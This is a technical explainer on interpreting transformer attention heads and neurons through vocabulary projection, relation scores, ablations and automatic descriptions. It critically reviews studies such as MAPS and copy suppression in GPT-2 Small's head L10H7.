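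| Layer 18, head 27 | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| Layer 24, head 20 | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| Layer 25, head 14 | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| Layer 30, head 28 | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

(The repeated entries are probably separate tokens that differ only in a leading space or something similar.)

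The jointly selected lists are less repetitive and easier to label, but not necessarily more accurate. Basile and colleagues label the first head "Politics", while its other list suggests the pandemic. Because the selection rule uses absolute values, it can select a token that the head consistently pushes down as easily as one it pushes up, so anyone looking for promoted tokens has to check the signs of the fitted coefficients.

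Changing the heads gives better evidence. To find heads for a concept, Basile and colleagues take a list of relevant tokens, such as country names, and rank heads by the share of their output's variance that these tokens explain. They then reverse the sign of the top-ranked heads' outputs. In Mistral-7B, reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced performance on questions whose answer was a country, while performance on other questions fell more gradually. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen for giving country names a high average logit harmed both groups of questions equally. Unlike a high average logit, a high share of variance shows that country names account for much of what a head writes.

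In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes images, reversing 16 heads chosen by matching pursuit removed 82% of colour words from captions, compared with 24% for heads chosen by average logit. The two selection methods differed less on toxic text from Mistral-7B. On one set of web prompts, reversing 32 heads reduced toxic output by 34% with matching pursuit and 29% with average logits. On a second set of prompts, reversing only eight heads reduced it slightly more with average logits.

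The choice of words still affects which heads the method finds. For Gemma3-12B, Basile and colleagues had to limit their sentiment words to single tokens, because words split into several tokens would have led the method to heads that produce individual letters.

Basile and colleagues point out that reversing a head's output changes what later layers receive as well as what reaches U directly. Their experiments therefore show that the selected heads matter for a concept, but not that the heads work by promoting the listed tokens.

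### Lexical task heads

Yang and colleagues found heads whose top tokens describe the task instead of giving the answer. They studied 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, in 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They call a head a lexical task head if, on at least 10% of the prompts in a given style, at least one of its top ten tokens matches a prepared list of words for the task. One style gives instructions, as in "The antonym of push is", and the other gives examples, as in "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push:". Head 22 in layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "opposite" and "reverse" on prompts of both styles.

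The threshold is well above chance if chance means drawing tokens at random. The list for the company task has 22 entries, and ten random tokens from Llama's vocabulary would include one of them about once in 600 prompts. But some lists that meet the threshold are still rather unclear. On a question about the maker of the Game Boy Advance, one head's top five tokens were "Quiz", "company", "itors", "ce" and "URI".

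A head could also qualify by copying a word from the instruction, since "The capital city of Japan is" contains "city". Prompts made of examples help rule this out. Head 25 in layer 16 still ranks "cities" first on "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which doesn't contain the word "city". On average, the two prompt styles shared 73% of a task's lexical task heads.

To test whether these heads affect the answer, Yang and colleagues ran prompts that did not state the task, such as "Japan:" alone. They replaced the heads' outputs with their average outputs on prompts about capitals, scaled up by a constant. Averaging over many countries was meant to keep the task but remove any particular answer. The replacement recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

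The answers came from other heads, whose top tokens include the answer. Yang and colleagues call these retrieval heads. As the team increased the output of the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads promoted the correct answer, and each added more to the answer's logit.

In an experiment with programming languages, moderately scaling up heads that promote "Python" had an indirect effect: the model completed JavaScript prompts in Python 90% of the time. With stronger scaling, the model just repeated the word "Python", as one would expect if the heads' direct contribution to the logits had overwhelmed everything else.

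### What a direct score leaves out

For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", direct logit attribution would credit head 25 in layer 16 with promoting "cities" rather than the answer, "Tokyo". It would count any help the head gives "Tokyo" through retrieval heads in those heads' scores. A head can therefore matter a great deal to an answer even when its own direct score for that answer is close to zero.

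Vocabulary projection may also fail to show what one component passes to another. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) tested this in a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture. Scoring the writing component through U and the receiving component by how its own layer represents tokens gave a correlation of −0.02, which suggests no connection. Scoring both by how the receiving layer represents tokens gave a correlation of 0.28, and the connected pairs beat a random control in 76% of cases.

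A large direct score can also overstate the effect of removing a head. Suppose an early head adds 2 to the logit of "bottom", and later heads respond to its output by subtracting a total of 1.8. Direct logit attribution gives +2 for the early head and −1.8 for the later ones, which are the correct terms in the sum that produces the logit. But if the early head is removed and the later layers are recomputed, the later heads no longer subtract 1.8, so the logit falls by only 0.2.

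Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a real case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model trained on web text and Python code. They measured how much of a head's output b remains in a later stream vector a with the projection ratio

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when no trace of it remains in that direction. For head 2 in layer 0 (both numbers start at zero), the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention part of layer 2, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the early head's output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted this output from what the layer-2 heads read through their OV matrices, the ratio stayed at 0.91. So most of the erasure was a response to the early head and not a coincidence.

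They then compared direct scores for the logit difference between the model's top two predictions, at every position in 30 training samples. The early head's scores correlated at −0.70 with the part of the later heads' scores that depended on it. On average, the later heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution. This cancellation would be easy to miss in an ordinary attribution. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, an earlier forum post about the same work, reports a correlation of only −0.16 when the later heads' entire outputs are used, possibly because those heads also do unrelated things.

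Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts on which the early head seems to help. In one, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and the head has a sizeable direct score favouring "bottom" over "top". They replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and the score hardly changed. The scores of four other heads with high attribution changed sharply under the same replacement. The early head was evidently not using the sentence about the cupboard, and its output happens to point towards "bottom" on any text.

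They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, so that accidental contributions average out, and adding activation patching, which replaces a component's output and reruns the rest of the model. Averaging works for logit differences because a component that happens to promote "bottom" raises the difference on some prompts but not on others. A token list doesn't benefit in the same way, since a head that writes nearly the same vector on every text keeps the same top tokens however many prompts the analyst averages. Subtracting the head's average output on unrelated text before projecting would remove this constant part.

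Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and leave open how far their findings extend to other components and model sizes. Oskin's results suggest that opposing contributions, at least, are widespread. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. However, he counted single feed-forward units and single internal dimensions of heads, so part of this cancellation happens inside a head and is already included in the head's total score. Opposite signs also don't show that one component is erasing another. Showing that requires an intervention like the one in GELU-4L.

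Direct scores were less reliable for early layers in Oskin's main model. A vector he added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the time it reached U, while one added in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths.

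## Inferring what a head does from the tokens it promotes

A single row of M in which "Paris" ranks first for "France" is weak evidence that a head supplies capitals. If it does, the capital should also rank first for many other countries, and the model should get worse at naming capitals without the head. In December 2024, Elhelo and Geva published a method called MAPS ("Mapping Attention head ParameterS"), along with tests of both predictions. An analyst can either choose a relation in advance and score every head on it, or take a single head and look for a pattern in its most salient tokens.

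### The relation score

A relation is a set of token pairs (s, t), such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). A head's relation score is the share of pairs for which t is among the top k tokens in the row for s:

φ_R(M) = (1 / |D_R|) · Σ_(s,t)∈D_R 1[t ∈ top_k(m_s)]

Here D_R is the set of pairs, |D_R| is the number of pairs, and m_s is the row of M for token s. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

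Take five pairs and a made-up head:

| Source | Target | Rank of the target in the source's row |
|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 1 |
| Egypt | Cairo | 4 |
| Japan | Tokyo | 2 |
| Chile | Santiago | 13 |
| Bulgaria | Sofia | 60 |

With k = 10, three of the five targets count, so the score is 0.6. It would be 0.2 with k = 1 and 0.8 with k = 25. The score at k = 10 doesn't depend on whether a capital ranks first or tenth, or on what the other nine tokens are.

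A head can also get this score without responding to the source. A second head that ranks "Paris", "Cairo" and "Tokyo" highest for every country would also score 0.6. Shuffling the pairs distinguishes the two heads. If each country is paired with the capital of the next country down (and Bulgaria with Paris), the second head still scores 0.6, while the first falls to zero unless it also ranks the wrong capitals highly.

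### Relations, settings and the 15% threshold

Elhelo and Geva collected 20 relations of four types: algorithmic (a word to its first letter), knowledge (a country to its capital), linguistic (an adjective to its comparative) and translation (English to French or Spanish). They scored the heads of GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. They kept only pairs in which both words were single tokens, then dropped any dataset with 30 or fewer pairs left. The capitals dataset has 32 pairs for Pythia and 45 for Llama-3.1.

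For most models, they computed the scores from the effective embedding (the output of the first feed-forward layer) instead of the plain embeddings E. They used E for heads in the first layer, which come before that feed-forward layer, and for Llama-3.1 70B, where it gave better results.

They set k to 10 for most relations and to 1 for copying words or names, for a stricter test. For Llama-3.1 they raised these to 25 and 3, because its larger vocabulary has more ways to write the same thing. For example, they list 13 tokens for "water" in Llama-3.1, including "Wasser" and "agua", and five in GPT-2.

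They counted a head as implementing a relation if its score reached 15%, which for capitals in Pythia means five countries out of 32. To check this threshold, they replaced W_OV with random matrices, with entries drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the trained matrices in that layer. In five of the models, no random matrix reached 15% on any relation. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

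The random matrices only partly address the concern that a low threshold might pick up similarity between token vectors rather than anything the head does. A random matrix destroys any resemblance between the vectors for "France" and "Paris", but a trained head that roughly copies its input would preserve it. Such a head could promote "Paris" for "France" just because the two vectors are close. Replacing W_OV with the identity matrix would test for this more directly.

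A head can also pass the threshold without distinguishing between countries. If it promoted the same ten capitals in every row, it would score 10/32, or 31%, which is twice the threshold. For Llama-3.1, with 25 places and 45 pairs, such a head could reach 56%. The best heads score well above that (97% in both Pythia models and 87% in Llama-3.1 70B), so they must be distinguishing between countries, but a head that scores 20% may not be.

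The risk is greatest when many sources share a few targets. The dataset that pairs nouns with pronouns has over 200 nouns, and a head that always promoted "he", "she", "it" and "they" could get nearly all of them right. The first-letter dataset has the same weakness, but the last-letter results provide a check. Heads that promoted letters indiscriminately should have reached the threshold for both, yet in Llama-3.1 70B, 19 heads reached it for a word's first letter and only two for its last letter.

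Elhelo and Geva computed a measure that could be used to identify heads that promote the same list of tokens for every input. For each token in the vocabulary, they found the head's top output, then counted the distinct outputs. A head with the same top output for every token would have a count of 1. They used this count to compare layers and found that it generally falls with depth, but they did not use it to screen relation scores.

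### Comparing relation scores with activity

To see whether the scores predict what heads write on real text, they ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about France". They took each head's output y_s at the source token, here "France", and recomputed the relation score, replacing the top k tokens of m_s with the top k tokens of y_s·U. They did this once with the head's attention restricted to the source token and once with normal attention, and correlated the results with the scores from M across all heads in the model.

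These are some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Relation | Correlation, attention restricted | Correlation, normal attention | Highest relation score of any head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Word to homophone | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Country to language | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
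| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Occupation to workplace | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

With restricted attention, 16 of the 19 relations available for this model had correlations between 0.71 and 0.95. Elhelo and Geva note that some of the weaker correlations occur where no head has a high relation score, so there may be little to correlate. That can't fully explain them, because homophones have an even lower best score but a correlation of 0.85.

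The test with restricted attention is less demanding than it looks, because when a head attends only to "France", only the bias and earlier layers' changes to the stream can make its scores differ from the France row of M. A high correlation therefore supports M's assumption that a token remains recognisable to heads in later layers, but it is little evidence that the model uses what those heads write. A few heads can also account for much of the correlation. In Llama-3.1 8B, only five of 1,024 heads reached the threshold for capitals.

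With normal attention, the result also depends on which tokens the head attends to. The correlation for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36, and in Pythia 6.9B the correlation for copying words fell from 0.88 to 0.45. Elhelo and Geva take such drops as a sign that a head may switch to a different operation depending on the context.

Head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small shows how much context can affect what a head does. Its score for copying names is 0.88 when computed from its weights. On "This is a document about" followed by a name, it scored only 0.23, but its score rose to 0.92 when the prompt first gave two names, each followed by a copy of itself. The score computed from the weights correctly showed that the head can copy names, but not when it would do so.

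This head was one of several that Wang and colleagues missed in their 2023 study of how GPT-2 Small predicts which of two people in a sentence should be named next. They identified three heads that copy names into the answer. Elhelo and Geva found all three from the weights, plus 21 others. Wang and colleagues had already identified six of those 21 as backups, which take over when the main heads are removed. Elhelo and Geva missed one other backup. An analysis of a single task can only find heads that are active in that task, so scoring every head's weights is a useful complement.

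### Names made of several tokens

M has rows only for single tokens, but the tokenizer splits many names into several. Earlier layers must combine these pieces at the name's last token before a head attends to it. To test whether relation scores still apply, Elhelo and Geva repeated the comparison with split sources for 11 relations in GPT-2 XL and the two Pythia models, using both restricted and normal attention.

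In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation for sources split into multiple tokens was higher than for single-token sources or at most 0.05 lower. In the other 11, it was up to 0.13 lower but still at least 0.63. For capitals in Pythia 12B, the correlation with normal attention was 0.85 for single-token countries and 0.87 for the 30 countries split into multiple tokens.

Splitting a name therefore does little additional harm, but the scores may still predict the head's output poorly. For copying names in Pythia 12B, which is one of the 53, the correlation under normal attention was 0.38 for single tokens and 0.33 for split names. The targets were also still single tokens, so the test doesn't cover a head that has to output the first token of a capital whose name takes two or three tokens.

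### Removing the heads

Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an average, to see what changes. For 13 relations, Elhelo and Geva wrote prompts that require the relation, such as "The capital of France is". They ablated heads in order of relation score, highest first, by setting their outputs to zero at only the last position of the prompt. They ablated at most 150 heads (250 in Llama-3.1 70B), skipped heads with a score of zero, and stopped early if accuracy reached zero.

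For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads, repeating this five times. They also removed the relation's own heads and tested the model on control tasks. These were other relations that shared few of those heads and on which the model had performed about as well before the removal.

These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Heads removed | Before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after |
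|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Country to language | 94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Noun to pronoun | 105 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Word to first letter | 150 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

Without the 75 heads, the model got every capital wrong but did as well as before on the control tasks. It still got 95% of the capitals right when 75 random heads were removed instead.

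The control tasks are a stronger comparison than the random heads. Elhelo and Geva drew the random heads from the whole network, whereas relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, so part of the difference could come from which layers lost heads. (Basile and colleagues matched the layers of their random heads for this reason.) The control tasks avoid this problem because they test the model with the same heads removed. Removal was less selective for comparatives, where it cut accuracy on the control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63.

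Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B reach the 15% threshold for capitals, so most of the 75 do not implement the relation under Elhelo and Geva's definition. The experiment supports using the relation score to rank heads, but it provides much less support for 15% as the boundary between heads that implement a relation and heads that don't.

The effects in Llama-3.1 were often weaker. In the 70B model, removing 118 heads reduced accuracy on capitals from 0.84 to 0.29, but removing 133 heads reduced accuracy on languages only from 0.96 to 0.90, and removing 154 heads left accuracy on pronouns at 0.98. In the 8B model, removing 19 heads reduced accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22, while removing 54 heads raised accuracy on translation into Spanish from 0.94 to 0.97. Elhelo and Geva report that the drops still exceeded those in both comparisons for nine of the 11 relations.

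A weak effect from removing heads doesn't prove that their token lists are wrong. Other heads may compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do. Removing the heads' outputs only at the last position also leaves intact what they wrote at earlier positions. If one of them had already added "French" to the residual stream at "France", a head with a low relation score for languages could copy it to the last position.

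A strong effect also doesn't show that the heads work by promoting the listed tokens. Removing heads, like the sign reversals by Basile and colleagues, changes what later layers receive, and many heads do several things. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the heads that passed the threshold for at least one relation did so in more than one of the four categories. Elhelo and Geva removed heads in groups, so the result doesn't establish what any one of the 75 contributes.

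### Describing a head without a hypothesis

An analyst using predefined relations can find only those relations. The 20 relations leave out most of what a head might do, including anything that pairs of single tokens can't express, such as idioms or a preference for certain positions. Elhelo and Geva therefore also built a procedure that starts from the head. They give GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the head's 150 salient pairs (30 source tokens with five outputs each). They prompt it to write one sentence about the inputs and one about the clearest pattern, or the word "Unclear".

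GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, and between 20% and 60% in the early and last layers.

Head 11 in layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade", so it seems to map a period of time to a longer one. This relation was not among the 20. Head 13 in layer 22 maps "periodontal" to "dental", "retinal" to "eye" and "echocardiography" to "cardiac".

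Even a readable list can be hard to describe correctly. Head 3 in layer 15 of the same model promotes years. Its outputs are 1943, 1941, 1940, 1930 and 1936 for "Roosevelt", and include 1920 and 1900 for "Edison". GPT-4o described the inputs as historical figures and terms, and the outputs as dates "relevant to their historical significance". But the list also pairs "lantern" with 1870, 1880, 1930, "Depression" and "railroad". The head may simply associate words with the period in which they were common, which would fit both "lantern" and "Roosevelt". The 150 pairs aren't enough to show which description is correct, but testing both on new words could.

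### What the human check measured

Five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads. For each head, they judged whether the lists had a pattern visible in at least 20 of the 30 rows. If they saw a pattern and GPT-4o had described one, they rated its description.

The students agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern. If both saw a pattern, the case counted as agreement even if GPT-4o described it wrongly. But its descriptions of visible patterns were mostly acceptable. The students rated fewer than 2% of them "poor", the lowest of four grades, which meant that the description didn't fit the pattern at all.

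GPT-4o described a pattern for 95% of the heads in which the students saw one. In 87% of the disagreements, it described a pattern that the students could not see. These percentages imply that the students saw a pattern in about half of the heads, that GPT-4o described one for about 36% of the rest, and that roughly a quarter of its descriptions were of patterns that the students could not see. The 62% figure is therefore better read as the share of heads that GPT-4o described than as the share with an identifiable function.

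The students could see GPT-4o's description while judging, which may have helped them see patterns they would otherwise have missed. The sample also contained only trained heads. Including lists from random matrices would have shown how often GPT-4o and the students both find a pattern in noise. That rate is unlikely to be zero, since the students in the 2022 study by Geva and colleagues found concepts in random vectors.

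Even a perfect score would have meant only that the descriptions match the lists. Elhelo and Geva did not use GPT-4o's descriptions to choose which heads to remove, so the ablation results apply only to the predefined relations. An analyst could combine the two approaches by turning a description into a new relation with pairs that GPT-4o has not seen, then scoring and removing the heads as before.

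### Automatic descriptions in 2025 and 2026

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) presents MAPS as its main example for attention heads. Most later methods describe the text a head responds to instead of the tokens it promotes, and several have controls that the GPT-4o procedure lacked.

Testing a description on text it should not fit penalizes vagueness, because a vague description would fit that text too. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does this for signals within heads in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. A language model writes a description from the 40 pairs of positions that activate a signal most strongly. Given a mix of the top 20 pairs and 20 random examples, a language model then judges which ones the description explains. Because the top 20 were also used to write the description, this doesn't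 test whether it applies to new text.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) describe attention features with explicit rules instead of prose. For each head of GPT-2 Small, they train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the head's output into many features, few of which are active at once. They then use the weights to find pairs of inputs that activate each feature. One feature in the first layer responds to "then" when "If" appears earlier in the text. Unlike M, a rule like this includes the token the head attends from as well as the token it attends to.

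Friedman and colleagues tested the rules by using them to predict whether a feature would be active on held-out text. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, although the predictions were worse in later layers. A set of 100 rules is easier to test than a sentence from GPT-4o, but it is less clearly an explanation. They also found rules under which a word turns a feature off. Such rules are hard to discover from strongly activating examples, because nothing has turned the feature off in those texts.

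In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave a language model examples of where a head attends and had it describe the head with a Python program that predicts the attention weights from the text alone. They did this for each of 1,664 heads in four models, then scored how well the predicted weights matched the actual ones, from 0 to 1.

The program written for a head was rarely the best one for it. In GPT-2 Small, a program written for another head did better in 95.8% of cases, and choosing the best program raised the average match from 0.46 to 0.61. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the share was 99.9%, and the average rose from 0.28 to 0.67. Testing each description on other heads can therefore reveal a weakness that testing it only on its own head would miss. Many heads mostly attend to the first token in the text, so a few generic programs fit many of them.

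Programs can also replace the attention weights they describe. When Hayes and colleagues substituted programs for a quarter of the heads, perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced. In TinyLlama, however, setting heads to zero did no more damage than using the programs until about a quarter of the heads had been changed. The researchers conclude that the model hardly needed the first heads they replaced, so the small rise in perplexity from replacing them is weak evidence that the programs describe those heads correctly.

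A single description also can't cover a head with several functions. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, split the QK and OV matrices of Llama 3.2-1B into singular vectors and had a language model describe the top three input directions of each type. For head 25 in layer 11, several descriptions concern Christmas, Halloween and other seasonal events. Another direction in that head responds to phrases about where someone or something is from.

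Many of the descriptions accurately predicted which texts would activate a direction, but Cho and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that the directions are meaningful. They cite work in which the same kind of procedure produced plausible explanations for random features. To test the directions, they set the singular value of the head's second query and key direction to zero. Attention from "pumpkin" to the earlier holiday words weakened, as the descriptions had suggested, which supports the description of where the head attends. They did not describe the output directions, so finding what the head adds to the prediction would still require a vocabulary projection.

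## What the suppressed tokens show

Analysts usually name a head after the tokens at the top of its list. The tokens at the bottom need separate interpretation, because a token can score low for three reasons. The head may lower that token's logit. The token may be at the far end of a contrast that covers much of the vocabulary. Or the head may leave the token's logit unchanged, and the score is negative only because centring subtracts an average that other tokens have raised.

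In the earlier three-token example, the head added nothing to the logit of "banana", and its score was negative only because of centring. This effect is tiny in a real vocabulary. If a head adds 5 to the logits of 50 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and doesn't change the rest, the average is about 0.005, so every other token gets a centred score of about −0.005. Ten of those tokens will still appear at the bottom of the list, and an analyst who sees them without their scores may well find a theme in them.

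The contrast between promoted and suppressed tokens is easiest to see in a small, rule-bound vocabulary. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. Many heads in its middle layers attend mainly to one row, column or box, or to a group of three. They lower the logits of digits already present and raise the logits of missing digits. Since every digit is either present or missing, an analyst learns little from the suppressed digits that couldn't be worked out from the promoted ones.

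### Skew and kurtosis

The shape of the full list helps to separate these cases. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used it to sort neurons, which are the individual units of a feed-forward layer. Each neuron has one fixed output vector w_out, so it has one list of scores, w_out·U. Two statistics describe the shape of the list:

skew = (1/V) · Σ_w ((s_w − m) / sd)³

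kurtosis = (1/V) · Σ_w ((s_w − m) / sd)⁴

Here V is the vocabulary size, and m and sd are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Skew is positive when the long tail is at the top of the list and negative when it is at the bottom. Kurtosis is high when a few scores are far from all the others, and it is 3 for a normal distribution. Both formulas subtract the mean, so centring doesn't change either value. Kurtosis can also help separate concepts mixed together in one vector.

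Three made-up components with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens show the difference:

| Scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 for 50 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.025 | +31.6 | 998 |
| −5 for 50 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.025 | −31.6 | 998 |
| +1 for half the tokens, −1 for the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gurnee and colleagues call neurons of these three types prediction, suppression and partition neurons. In a GPT-2 Medium model, they found a neuron that raises the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another that lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. A third raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't. An analyst who saw only the third neuron's ten lowest tokens might look for a shared meaning in word fragments that have only the missing space in common.

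In five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting weights, prediction neurons became more common after about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on GPT-2 using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

A suppressed token may still be the correct one. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years, for example, tends to be active just before a year. They suggest that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that they combine with prediction neurons for the same tokens to produce a better-calibrated estimate.

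An attention head has a different list for each source token, so an analyst has to compute these statistics one row of M at a time. Averaging the rows first could hide suppression. If a head suppresses only the token it attends to, each row has a different token at the bottom, and averaging over 50,000 rows nearly erases the suppression of each one.

For neurons in newer models, the sign of the skew is not enough. A strongly active neuron in GPT-2 always adds its output vector to the stream. Llama, Gemma and OLMo (an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI) use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe what such a neuron writes as

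Swish(x · w_gate) · (x · w_in) · w_out

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If x·w_in is negative while the gate is open, the neuron subtracts w_out, which promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list. Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out reverses the list but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, just as flipping the signs of a pair of singular vectors does for a head.

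One gated neuron in the last layers of OLMo-7B can either promote or suppress the same word. It promotes "when" if the residual stream contains other words about time but not yet "when" itself. If the other words about time are missing too, it suppresses "when" further. Based on its output weights alone, it could be called either a prediction neuron or a suppression neuron.

### Copy suppression

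Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, or L10H7, is a well-documented case of active suppression. It is the head on which McDougall and colleagues tested the effective embedding. They call what it does copy suppression and divide it into three steps, which the phrase "All's fair in love and war" illustrates:

1. At "and", components in earlier layers predict that the next token will be "love", because "love" has just appeared.
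2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

Suppressing "love" makes "war" more likely even if the head gives "war" a score of zero. Suppose that without the head "love" has a probability of 60%, "war" 20% and all other tokens together 20%. If the head subtracts 2 from the logit of "love" and changes nothing else, "love" drops to 17% and "war" rises to 42%. The head can therefore help the model reach the right answer even if "war" is not near the top of the head's list of promoted tokens.

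McDougall and colleagues first checked whether this happens in ordinary web text. They looked at the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its total reduction in loss. In 80% of a sample of these, a token already in the text was among the model's ten most likely next tokens before the head acted, received one of the head's two highest attention weights, and was among the ten tokens that the head lowered most. In one text, after "successfully stopped cocaine and", the head lowered "cocaine", and the next word was "alcohol".

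Most of the head's effect on the loss came from what it adds directly to the logits, not from its influence on later layers, so vocabulary projection suits this head well.

The weights give separate evidence for the second and third steps. For the third, 84.70% of tokens are among the ten lowest in their own row of M_eff, and 98.86% are in the lowest 5%.

For the second step, McDougall and colleagues calculated how strongly the head would attend to source token s if the stream at the current position held a prediction of token t:

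score(t, s) = u_tᵀ · W_QK · FF₀(e_s)ᵀ

For 95.72% of tokens t in the vocabulary, the source token with the highest score is t itself. The head evidently responds to the tokens the model is about to predict. Because GPT-2 uses the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens, the result could also arise if the head simply matched the current token with earlier copies of it. But replacing u_t with the effective embedding of t, which represents t as the current token, made the match much weaker.

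The 78.24% agreement on real text, also reported earlier, supports the third step.

### How much of the head this explains

These percentages show that the head can suppress copies, but not how much of its work consists of doing so. To estimate that, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from the head and measured how closely the model's predictions still matched the originals. They reduced the contributions of the source tokens in two ways:

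- From each contribution, they kept only the part that lies along the source token's own output vector, and only if that part was negative. This preserves the lowering of "love" when the head attends to "love", and discards whatever else the head writes.
- They kept contributions only from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at the current position. They replaced the others with averages.

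They measured the change in the model's predictions by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The share of the head's effect that survives is

1 − D_reduced / D_averaged

D_reduced is the average divergence between the original predictions and those made with the reduced head. D_averaged is the same quantity when the head's entire direct contribution is replaced with its average. Comparing the two shows how much of the head's effect remains after the reductions. Both reductions together preserved 76.9% of the effect, while the first alone preserved 81.1% and the second alone 95.2%. On the 1% of predictions where the head matters most, the two together preserved 88.1%.

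Copy suppression explains the head's average benefit better than it explains the many small changes the head makes to individual predictions. The reduced head preserved 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when the effect was measured by the size of the change in loss at each prediction, regardless of direction. The head makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them, and these changes partly cancel in the average.

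McDougall and colleagues also applied the same procedure to every other head in the last three layers. L10H7's 76.9% was the highest figure, but many other heads came out above 50%. This may be because the second reduction keeps the source tokens that already have a high predicted probability, and changing the logit of a likely token affects the KL divergence most, whichever head makes the change.

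Part of the remainder is probably still copy suppression. In 42% of cases on real text, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of these, the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons", or the same word with a space in front. The reduced head keeps only what lies along the source token's own vector, so it loses much of the suppression of variants. An analyst who checks only whether the exact source token is the most suppressed would also miss these cases.

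The larger gap is that the test doesn't explain when the head acts, because the reduced head keeps the original attention weights. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed these weights using only how strongly the stream predicts each source token, they preserved just 25% of the effect. Including variants of each token and fitting a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary raised the figure to 61%. Something else in the stream also affects where the head attends, but they could not identify it.

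### "Negative" heads in narrow tasks

Before this work, L10H7 seemed to make the model worse. In the name-prediction task that Wang and colleagues studied, the model should complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went out, Mary gave milk to" with "John". The three copying heads, or name movers, promote "John". L10H7 and L11H10 suppress it, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. Within that task, it's hard to see why training would produce heads that suppress the right answer.

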